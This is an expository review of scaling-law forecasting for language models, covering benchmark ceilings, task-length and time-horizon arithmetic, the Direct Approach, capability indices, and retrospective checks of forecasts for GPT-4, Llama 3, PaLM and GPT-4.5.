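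Knowing a model's compute improves predictions less than the smooth curves suggest. On later models, the S-curve's average error, measured with the same lopsided penalty, was only about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignores compute. There is also less evidence for the curve's shape than the number of models suggests, because most are variants of a small set of base models. Only 26 bases appear at least ten times in any of the four periods. Hundreds of versions of Llama 3 8B provide a lot of evidence about what post-training can do at one level of compute, but none about the effect of doubling it.

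Zhang and colleagues also compared the curves with the scores of the original base models. Base models were already fairly close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. On those two benchmarks, a forecast of the base model's score would miss most of the performance developers can get from the model.

Base models trained with more compute sometimes scored lower on the leaderboard than those trained with less, whereas the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently with compute. The paper concludes that the gains from extra pretraining are more reliably visible after post-training. The chess results support this, since pretraining loss predicted scores after RL better than scores before it. But the leaderboard comparison is uneven, because it compares individual base models with the best of many post-trained models,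 and the best score among many varies less than a single model's score.

The paper gives the height of each curve at 10^24 FLOP but not the constants needed to calculate the gain per doubling of compute. It gives slopes for a related model, which predicts the attainable score from the number of parameters and the release date. If that model uses natural logarithms, doubling the parameters from 13 billion to 26 billion raises the attainable score on MMLU-Pro from 52% to 60% at the latest date in the data. On MATH Level 5, the score rises only from 94% to about 96% because it is already close to the maximum.

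For mathematics, release date mattered far more than size. At the earliest date in the data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 was 3%. On MMLU-Pro, the attainable score for a model of that size rose over time from 15% to 52%. These figures hold parameter count fixed rather than training compute, so some of the increase may come from training on more tokens. Better data and better post-training probably account for much of the rest, but the analysis can't separate their effects.

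Leaked test questions are another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage using a different pair of tests. They checked whether models released after the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, scored higher on it than expected from their results on an older set of problems. Across 90 models, they found a small advantage that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), though the result doesn't rule out a modest effect.

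## Task length and capability indices: what a doubling buys on scales without a ceiling

Unlike benchmark accuracy, the length of the tasks a model can finish has no upper limit, and a small rise in accuracy can greatly extend it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that benchmarks of short tasks therefore understate the value of further scaling for users who need long tasks done.

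### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose a task takes *H* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The model then finishes the task with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a success rate of 50%, a model with 99% accuracy per step can handle 69 steps. With 99.5% it can handle 138, and with 99.9% it can handle 693. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy thus makes the task length ten times as long. When accuracy is high, −ln(p) is almost equal to the error rate, 1 − p, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

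The same formula explains why progress on single steps can seem to stall while task length keeps doubling. A model needs 91.7% accuracy per step to handle 8 steps, 95.8% for 16, 97.9% for 32 and 98.9% for 64. A single-step benchmark would show gains of 4.1, 2.1 and 1.1 points over those three doublings of length.

With a constant error rate, the formula predicts that a model's time horizon at 50% success is about 3.1 times (ln(0.5)/ln(0.8)) its horizon at 80%. METR reports a ratio of about 5, according to Fogelson and colleagues, so success falls off more gradually with task length than predicted. This would happen if tasks of equal length differed in difficulty, or if some of the extra time in longer tasks added no risk of failure.

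### Error rates that rise during a task

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same at every step and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, and their experiments show that accuracy often isn't constant.

Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or know any facts, so its mistakes came from carrying out the steps. The models came from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and had 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

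All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having answered every turn correctly. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, but the researchers didn't try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

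To find out why accuracy dropped, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so the length of the text caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, which means that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

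Model size helped with only one of these problems. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering had stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Hiding the older turns from a model that didn't reason also helped, but asking models to check their own totals didn't reliably solve the problem.

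The researchers then measured how many additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% success. Without written reasoning, no model they tested managed more than six. The reasoning models managed many more, and the formula converts their results into an error rate per step.

| Model (2025) | Steps completed at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
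| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The first and last models differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in implied accuracy per step and by a factor of 18 in task length. The task is artificial, and a short program would do it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed published records of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. That judgement is subjective because it is often unclear which step was wrong.

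### The return to compute, predicted and measured

Combining the task-length formula with the scaling law for loss relates task length to compute. If the error rate per step falls only as fast as the reducible loss, about 10% per doubling of compute, then task length grows as C^0.154. With ten times the compute, a model can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long. Doubling the task length takes six and a half doublings of compute.

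Measured time horizons have grown much faster than that. The LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combines METR's horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Across all the models with both figures, ten times the compute goes with a horizon about 5 times as long. The fit is better for GPT models alone, with a factor of 3.2, but it uses only four data points.

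The post can't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, as its author acknowledges. Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. Compute explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and release date explains more. If algorithms triple effective compute each year while physical compute quadruples, each physical doubling comes with about 0.8 extra doublings of effective compute from algorithms. Correcting for this would reduce the factor of 5 to about 2.5 and the factor of 3.2 to about 1.9, if compute and algorithms advanced in step across the sample.

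Whitfill and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, either Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5, where the training methods are nearly identical. They estimate a return to compute of 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

| Basis of the estimate | Exponent | Horizon after ten times the compute | Gain per doubling | Doublings of compute to double the horizon |
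|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step error falls like reducible loss | 0.154 | 1.4 times | 11% | 6.5 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 0.454 | 2.8 times | 37% | 2.2 |
| LessWrong post, GPT models only | 0.509 | 3.2 times | 42% | 2.0 |
| LessWrong post, all models | 0.694 | 4.9 times | 62% | 1.4 |

The estimate of 0.454 deserves the most weight, but it rests on only 30 data points from two model families, and most of the horizons are inferred from benchmark scores. The Llama models were run on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually runs them. The points cover about four orders of magnitude of compute and level off slightly at the top of that range.

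Part of that levelling off may come from Meta training all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with relatively little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. The fit then explained 95% of the variation, up from 91%.

A curve with diminishing returns fits even better, at 97%. If that curve is right, each further doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by a smaller percentage than the last. A slowdown in compute would then delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

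Their adjustment also links loss directly to task length. Because they derived the adjusted compute from the loss, an exponent of 0.454 for compute implies that the horizon grows roughly as the inverse cube of the reducible loss (0.454/0.154 ≈ 2.9). Halving the reducible loss would make the horizon nearly eight times as long, whereas the simple model of independent steps predicts only a doubling.

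### What could fill the gap

One likely reason Whitfill and colleagues found a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.4 is that the loss on the steps of a task falls faster than the loss on general text. Better algorithms can't explain the difference, because the methods barely change within a family. The law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark accuracy allows a rough test of how much the faster fall explains. For a problem with a fixed number of steps, the logarithm of accuracy is proportional to the logarithm of accuracy per step, so both shrink towards zero at the same rate. Their exponent of 0.373 for GSM8K would make tasks 2.4 times as long for ten times the compute, while their exponent of 0.184 for ARC-Easy would make them only 1.5 times as long. On step-by-step mathematics, the faster fall would therefore account for most of the gap between 1.4 and 2.8.

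Self-correction would increase how much any given improvement adds to task length. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and never repairs one can handle 69 steps at 50% success. With the same error rate on first attempts, it can handle 138 steps if it repairs half its mistakes and 693 if it repairs nine tenths of them. If larger models repair a larger share of their mistakes, task length will grow faster with compute than we would predict from first attempts alone.

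Post-training can lengthen the tasks a model can complete without changing its pretraining loss. In the single-turn experiment, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps without written reasoning, while R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, completed over 100. This matters most for comparisons across model generations, such as the LessWrong post. One commenter on the post noted that R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both trained to reason with RL, lie above a line through the older GPT models. Another warned that counting operations will become misleading as RL grows, because generating text uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining does.

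The units may account for some of the remaining gap. METR measures tasks by human working time, and a task that takes twice as long doesn't necessarily have twice as many places to fail. If the number of risky steps grows only as the 0.7 power of human time, the horizon at 50% success is 5 times the horizon at 80%, which matches the ratio METR found. Ten times the compute would then multiply the horizon by about 1.7 instead of 1.4. This explains little of the gap, and variation in task difficulty could produce the same fivefold ratio without explaining any of the gap.

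Whitfill and colleagues also use the growth of METR's horizons to estimate how fast algorithms improve. They subtract the growth in physical compute and attribute the rest to algorithms, including post-training. Their estimate is a factor of 3.5 a year, close to earlier estimates based on loss, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 2 to 37.

### The Direct Approach: how long a model can pass for human

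Another way to turn loss into a length is to calculate how much text a judge must read to tell whether a person or a model wrote it, as Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) do in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, assumes that indistinguishability implies competence. For example, if experts can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as capable of producing such papers.

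The calculation treats the reducible loss as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between human text and the model, which is correct if the irreducible loss is the true unpredictability of human text. This divergence is the average evidence, in nats per token, that an ideal judge reading human text gets that a human rather than the model wrote it.

Suppose the judge starts with even odds and stops on reaching 90% confidence either way. That takes odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats of evidence. The judge is wrong one time in ten, so the average net evidence at the end is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 nats. The expected number of tokens is therefore

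k ≈ slowdown × 1.76 / (L − E)

The slowdown is how many times as much text a human expert needs as an ideal judge. At Chinchilla's reducible loss of about 0.25 nats, an ideal judge needs about 7 tokens. With a slowdown of 50, an expert needs about 360, the length of a short blog post.

*k* is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, so it grows by 11% per doubling of compute, the same rate as task length in the simple step model. Suppose a model has to pass for human over 7,000 tokens, or about 5,000 words, a typical length for a scientific paper. With Chinchilla as the starting point and a slowdown of 50, this requires about 1.5 × 10^32 FLOP of training compute.

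The answer is extremely sensitive to its inputs, because making *k* ten times as large takes about 3 million times as much compute. If the slowdown is 10 instead of 50, the compute requirement rises about 36,000-fold. Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from Epoch AI's staff. The central range was about 10 to 290 for the slowdown and about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length over which a model must pass as human. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment that could narrow the range for the slowdown, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and signal when they are 90% sure who wrote it.

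The scaling law is also uncertain. Using the corrected Chinchilla constants in the same example reduces the requirement from 1.5 × 10^32 to about 8 × 10^29 FLOP. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, an outside explanation of the method, also reports that the correction makes the forecast dates earlier. The original forecast, which included assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms as well, gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

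### Objections to the Direct Approach

Even if all its assumptions hold, the method gives only an upper bound on the compute needed, because a model can be competent and still easy to tell from a human. A program that plays Go better than any human is an example. Post-training makes such models the usual case, since developers reward correct answers rather than humanlike writing. This may be why measured task length has grown faster than the 11% per doubling that applies to passing for human.

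Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, likes Epoch's general idea but questions how Epoch treats the judge. A judge with a constant slowdown could notice the slowdown and adjust for it, so Sempere thinks real judges also misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way.

Sempere also doubts that the judge's confidence will be close to the threshold when the judge stops. A model may write almost perfectly but occasionally give itself away, as image generators once did with malformed hands. Suppose a model makes one such slip every 10,000 tokens, and people make it a million times less often. The formula averages the evidence from these slips over all tokens, so it predicts detection after about 1,400 tokens. But a judge learns almost nothing until the first slip, after 10,000 tokens on average, and then immediately becomes almost certain.

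Barnett and Besiroglu assume that language is stationary and ergodic so that they can apply an average loss to long texts. This means roughly that a long enough sample has the same statistics as the whole. Sempere wonders whether the assumption holds for papers that contain new discoveries, since the earlier text may contain nothing like them.

The mixture of training data is a more serious problem. In the discussion of *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett's less technical account of the method, a commenter points out that developers have probably already used most of the scientific papers they can get. Adding other text could keep lowering the average loss without making the model better at science. Chinchilla's formula describes general internet text, so its reducible loss may be a poor guide to the amount of evidence in a scientific paper. The fitted floor could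 also be higher than the true unpredictability of human text, in which case a judge would have more evidence than the formula implies.

Barnett writes that the method will most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he expects existing alternatives to be even worse. For judging what a doubling of compute achieves, the method's most useful idea is to treat reducible loss as evidence per token. Small falls in loss can then matter in a long text, because a difference of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 140 nats over 7,000 tokens.

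### Capability indices

A capability index also has no ceiling, but it measures general ability instead of the length of a task or text. One way to build it is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most between models. According to Fogelson and colleagues, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used this method and found that the main component correlates with the logarithm of training compute.

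They first converted each accuracy *a* to ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as one from 98.2% to 99.3%. Without the conversion, models would look almost equally capable on a benchmark that most of them have nearly solved.

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes a different route that copes with models tested on different benchmarks. It builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model *m* has a capability θ, each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *d* and a slope *a*, and the expected score is

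score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b × (θ_m − d_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises from there. The fitting procedure estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. If one model has results on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B put them on a common scale.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 scores 50%, and a model at 145 scores 73%, which is 23 points higher. A rise from 155 to 160 is the same increase in capability, but it adds only 3 points, from 95% to 98%. The index needs harder benchmarks to distinguish models in this higher range.

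The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Steady growth on the index would therefore mean exponential growth in task length.

The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Developers can train for particular tests and choose which results to publish, although Epoch AI reduces the second problem by running tests itself. There is some evidence that developers of open models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the gap between open and proprietary models look smaller than it is. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model. A model's index value can shift slightly when new data is added, even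 if its own benchmark scores don't change.

### Index points per doubling of compute

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on the index has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimates that training compute grew 4.17-fold a year from 2018, or 2.06 doublings a year. Dividing 15 by 2.06 gives a rough gain of 7.3 points per doubling of physical compute.

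By Forethought's round numbers, effective compute doubles about 3.6 times a year, which works out to 4.2 points per doubling. If algorithmic progress takes anywhere from 5 to 14 months to halve the compute requirement, the result is between about 3.4 and 5.1 points.

These figures are calculated from separate trends, not measured directly, and are best read as upper bounds on the gain from each doubling of pretraining compute. The 15 points include gains from everything that improved during the year, such as post-training, longer reasoning at the time of use, and data chosen to suit the benchmarks. Dividing by physical compute alone also attributes gains from better algorithms to compute. The bounds assume that training compute kept growing at its earlier pace after April 2024. If it grew more slowly, the same 15 points would be spread over fewer doublings, and the bounds would be higher.

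Time horizons give a lower figure than 4.2 index points. With a return to compute of 0.454, each doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by 0.454 of a doubling, or about 2.3 points at 5 points per horizon doubling. The estimates cover different periods: Whitfill and colleagues' return is consistent with METR's horizons doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025, whereas 15 points a year implies a doubling every four months. The gap between 2.3 and 4.2 points is about the size we would expect if post-training had raised capabilities faster than the efficiency factor allows for, but errors in any of the four rates could also produce it.

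### Why the choice of scale changes the answer

A score with a ceiling can rise only so far, so the gain per doubling must shrink towards zero as compute keeps doubling. A different measure of the same ability may show no such decline. In the table below, a model starts with an error rate of 5% per step, and each doubling of compute reduces that rate by 10%. The last column is the negative base-10 logarithm of the error rate, so 2 means one error in 100 steps and 3 means one in 1,000.

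| Doublings | Step accuracy | Points added by the next doubling | Steps at 50% success | Steps added by the next doubling | Orders of magnitude of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 0.50 | 14 | 1.5 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 98.3% | 0.17 | 39 | 4.4 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 99.4% | 0.06 | 114 | 13 | 2.22 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 0.02 | 327 | 36 | 2.67 |

Each doubling of compute adds less accuracy than the last but more steps, and on the logarithmic scale it always adds 0.046. Returns to compute can therefore be diminishing, increasing or constant for the same model, depending on the scale.

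Whether a developer with a fixed budget can catch up with a leader whose budget keeps growing also depends on the scale. Fogelson and colleagues proved that the developer always catches up eventually on a measure with a ceiling. In their illustration, better chips and algorithms increase the fixed-budget developer's effective compute about fourfold a year, while the leader's grows about elevenfold because its spending rises too.

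For measures without a ceiling, the boundary is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The number of doublings that each developer has completed grows in proportion to time, so the leader ends up with about 1.8 times as many as the other. Taking another logarithm turns this fixed ratio into a fixed difference. If a measure *P* grows smoothly without limit, the gap closes only if *P* grows more slowly than this, so that

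P(C) / log log C → 0 as C grows

The criterion concerns the gap between two developers, which can stay constant even as the gain per doubling shrinks. If a measure equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of doublings, going from 10 doublings to 11 adds 0.14, while going from 100 to 101 adds only 0.014. Yet a developer who always has 1.8 times as many doublings as another stays about 0.85 ahead.

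Time horizon grows far faster than log log C. Fogelson and colleagues simulate both developers starting at GPT-4's level, assuming that the leader's horizon keeps doubling every seven months. With their constants, after ten years the developer with the fixed budget succeeds on about 97% of one-hour tasks and the leader on almost 100%, but the leader's horizon is about 200 times as long as the other developer's. They present this as an illustration, not a forecast.

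Which of these gaps matters depends on the use. An engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours needs accuracy over a fixed interval, so a cheaper model will eventually do almost as well. Someone who wants to hand over the longest possible project will keep benefiting from larger models. If a dangerous capability does most of its harm once a model reaches a certain level, many developers may eventually reach that level, and a lead beyond it may matter little. Similarly, chess engines can keep getting stronger relative to one another, although an engine running on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion.

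## How loss-based forecasts have turned out

Researchers who test a scaling law usually have the large model's results before they publish, so they can try several curves and report the one that fits. Someone who records a forecast before the large model is finished cannot do this, so a successful forecast is better evidence that the method works. Developers have published few such forecasts, and the best documented are OpenAI's for GPT-4.

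### Two advance forecasts for GPT-4

In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI described how it forecast the model's final loss on the company's own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted

L(C) = a × C^−b + c

to models that it had trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here *c* is the irreducible loss. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run began and used no partial results from it. The final loss landed very close to the curve, at least 13 doublings of compute beyond the models behind the fit. OpenAI showed this in a chart and gave no numerical error.

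The other forecast was for HumanEval, which has 164 short programming problems. OpenAI registered it before training ended, using only information from before training began, and based it on models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute (10 doublings). The formula was

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^−k

where the pass rate of a problem is the share of sampled programs that solve it. This resembles the direct law of Krajewski and colleagues, except that they take the logarithm of an average score and OpenAI averaged the logarithms. The difference matters when problems vary in difficulty. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but the averaged logarithms correspond to a rate of 30%. If the second rate drops to 1%, the average only slips to 45.5%, while the other figure falls to 9.5%. OpenAI's measure therefore depends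 heavily on the problems that a model finds hardest.

A problem that a small model never solves would break the formula, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is minus infinity. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, 9% of the test, and used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It sorted the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, which had 23 problems, and described that forecast as very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

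These results are impressive over such a long range, but the method works only for problems that much smaller models already solve occasionally, so it could not have predicted an ability that those models lacked. OpenAI published no forecast of the score on all 164 HumanEval problems. It also forecast the HumanEval pass rate directly from compute, without using the loss. OpenAI therefore tested a law relating compute to loss and another relating compute to one skill, but not a function linking loss to skill.

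### Hindsight Neglect

In the same report, OpenAI described a task where extrapolation would have failed. In this task, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose a woman accepts a 90% chance of winning $20 and a 10% chance of losing $10, and then loses. The right answer is yes, because the bet gains $17 on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the solved examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. In all of them, the good bets happen to win and the bad ones happen to lose, but the final question doesn't follow this pattern.

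A model that guesses scores about 50%. One that uses the shortcut "yes if she won" gets every question wrong, while one that works out the expected value gets every question right, so accuracy can fall as models improve and then rise again. OpenAI's older models did get worse with size on this task, but GPT-4 scored close to 100%. Extrapolating from the older models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

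This example was chosen after the fact, and nobody had registered a forecast for GPT-4 on the task. The models also differed in more than size, so post-training or better data may have contributed to the reversal. Still, a score can get worse over several model sizes while the loss improves, and the loss curve doesn't show where the score will change direction.

### Llama 3 on ARC Challenge

Meta forecast the accuracy of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by first predicting its loss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this two-stage method for ARC Challenge, the school science test that the model ladder of Bhagia and colleagues predicted poorly. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. Using the best model at each budget, it fitted a line relating compute to the loss on correct answers. It then used an S-shaped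 curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

The 405B model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the largest budget in the fit, or about 12 doublings. Meta reports that the forecast slightly underestimated the final score. As with GPT-4's loss, the size of the error appears only in a chart. Meta notes that the method allows a forecast before pretraining starts but doesn't date this one, so it can't count as a forecast recorded in advance.

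In the second stage, Meta fitted the S-curve to its older Llama 2 models as well as the small ones, which gave it data the ladder lacked. The largest Llama 2 had used about a fiftieth of the 405B model's compute, so the link from loss to accuracy had to extend over fewer than 6 doublings instead of 12. Llama 2's different tokenizer and data mix could have distorted the curve, but evidently did little harm here.

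ARC Challenge was also easy to forecast by then. After post-training, the 405B model scores 96.9% and the 70B model 94.8%. Near the top of an S-curve, even a sizeable error in the loss barely changes the predicted accuracy. A forecast for GPQA, where the same two models score 51.1% and 46.7%, would have been a harder test. Meta says it used the approach for "benchmark data sets" but shows the result for only one.

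Meta also used the scaling runs to predict that the best use of its compute budget was a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. It trained one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Testing the prediction would require training a second model with the same amount of compute. Meta did find that the loss depends less on the exact split between parameters and tokens at larger budgets, so a moderate error would have raised the loss only slightly.

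### Finnveden's curves from GPT-3 to GPT-4

Outsiders don't have a developer's small models or loss measurements, so in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden used the published results of the eight GPT-3 models. He grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant his estimate of the best possible result. He then fitted straight lines and S-curves to the scores against the logarithm of the loss, and used Kaplan and colleagues' formulas to estimate how much compute each lower loss would take.

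Finnveden explicitly assumed that models with equal loss have equal abilities, and hoped that deviations on single benchmarks would average out. He expected the S-curves to be somewhat too pessimistic and the lines too optimistic above 90%. He didn't extrapolate linearly for three categories (arithmetic, unscrambling words and a reasoning test built to fool language models) because their scores clearly didn't follow a straight line.

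He forecast that near-optimal scores on these benchmarks would take at least three more orders of magnitude of compute, which would have cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought developers would more likely than not reach those scores after five or six orders of magnitude if they kept scaling the same kind of model. Better software, he thought, might lower the requirement by about one order of magnitude.

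Google's PaLM gave the first check. It had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden added it to a graph whose S-curves used only the GPT-3 results:

- SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was above the trend.
- Common sense and reading were on it.
- Sentence completion, resolving pronouns, and factual questions were below it.

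PaLM's average across the categories was right on the trend. Finnveden didn't read much into that, because he had weighted the categories arbitrarily. PaLM also came two years after GPT-3 and used improved methods, so only matching the old trend was arguably a little disappointing.

The check also has a bias in the other direction. Google didn't publish PaLM's loss on a comparable text, so Finnveden used a formula to estimate it from the model's size and data. For GPT-3, he used the measured loss, which was slightly higher than the formula implied. If PaLM's true loss was also higher than the formula implied, its scores were better for that loss than the graph suggests.

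In May 2023 Finnveden added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. By then he had switched to the Chinchilla formula for the reducible loss. The switch made the forecasts more optimistic even before he added the new models, because the formula predicts the same gain from less compute. He had to correct the step from compute to loss, which is usually the more dependable one, while the link between loss and score hardly changed.

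For PaLM 2 he had only a leaked size and token count, which imply about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. He considered anything from 3.9 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 plausible, depending on how efficiently Google had used that compute. The average score was slightly above the trend at the low end of this range and slightly below it at the high end, so the result was consistent with either a good forecast or a mildly wrong one.

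For GPT-4, Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times PaLM's compute and about 64 times GPT-3's. OpenAI had published scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he used. GPT-4 beat the trend on ARC Challenge, matched it on HellaSwag and fell short on WinoGrande (pronouns) and DROP (reading with arithmetic). The average was again on the trend, though he had again expected it to be slightly higher because of better algorithms and fine-tuning.

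The 2020 curves and the claim about three to six orders of magnitude count as advance forecasts, since Finnveden published them before any of the three models existed. The GPT-4 check is closer to a reconstruction, because he had changed the horizontal axis and added PaLM to the fit. Scores became near-optimal sooner on some tests than on the average across tests. A later version of GPT-4 scores 96.4% on ARC Challenge in Meta's comparison. If it used about as much compute as the original GPT-4, that is less than two orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used.

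Another outsider published a forecast of GPT-4 in February 2023, a month before its release, using scaling laws and what was known about GPT-3. In *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, the forecaster calls the neglect of algorithmic advances the method's biggest limitation. For example, extrapolating from text-only models would not have revealed that GPT-4 could take images as input.

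### Averages and single tasks

Owen (2024), at Epoch AI, tested extrapolation more systematically in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* He collected results for eleven model architectures spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, then predicted the larger models' scores using only the smaller models' scores. He made these predictions after the results were known, but he scored them all by the same rule, which makes it harder to select only the successes.

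When Owen extrapolated by one order of magnitude of compute (3.3 doublings), his forecast of the average BIG-Bench Hard score was off by 6 percentage points. His forecasts for individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by 18 points on average, which on a four-option test is the difference between guessing (25% correct) and getting 43% right. He still found these forecasts to be better than chance.

The gap fits the finding of Lourie and colleagues that only 39% of tasks followed a regular curve. BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks. If the forecast for each were off by 18 points independently, the errors would mostly cancel, and the average would be off by about 4 points (18/√23). The actual error was 6 points, which suggests that models tend to beat or miss their forecasts on many tasks at once. Averaging can't remove this shared error. One likely source is that Owen's models came from different developers,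 whose data and methods produced different performance from the same amount of compute.

This may also be why his errors are larger than those in controlled experiments, where the fitted laws were typically off by 2 to 5 points on a single benchmark. The researchers trained their small and large models on the same data and mostly chose benchmarks with visible trends.

### GPT-4.5 and the claim of unchanged returns

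GPT-4.5 should have been the next clear test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes it as the company's largest model so far and an example of scaling up pretraining with more compute and data. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, describing the aim as "another 10x jump", which required spreading training over several computing clusters.

On the day GPT-4.5 was released, Kantrowitz asked Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, whether returns to scale had begun to tail off. "No, we are seeing the same returns," Chen replied in Kantrowitz's *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (2025). He added that OpenAI projects each model's performance from all its earlier ones, and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection for the next order of magnitude.

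OpenAI published none of the numbers needed to check this: no loss, no compute figure and no advance forecast. Even the factor of ten is uncertain. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* infers "possibly 10x" from a remark in the announcement about orders of magnitude, and Chen counted efficiency improvements along with compute. If better methods supplied a factor of 3, a tenfold gain would need only 3.3 times as many operations. Outside estimates of the cost also differ. Fast Company Middle East suggested that training a model of this size could cost nearly $1 billion, while Epoch AI later put the cost slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4.

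Under the Chinchilla formula, "the same returns" could mean that ten times GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP would lower the loss by about 0.04 nats, which is 2% of the total loss and 30% of the reducible part. A model whose loss matched that forecast exactly could still disappoint its users.

GPT-4.5 disappointed many users. According to Fast Company Middle East, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, found everything a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to. He still regarded the improvement as a measurement of what a developer gets from pretraining a bigger model alone. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of query. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4.5 in many areas, possibly because of newer training data. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*,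 notes that OpenAI announced the model's deprecation about six weeks after launch.

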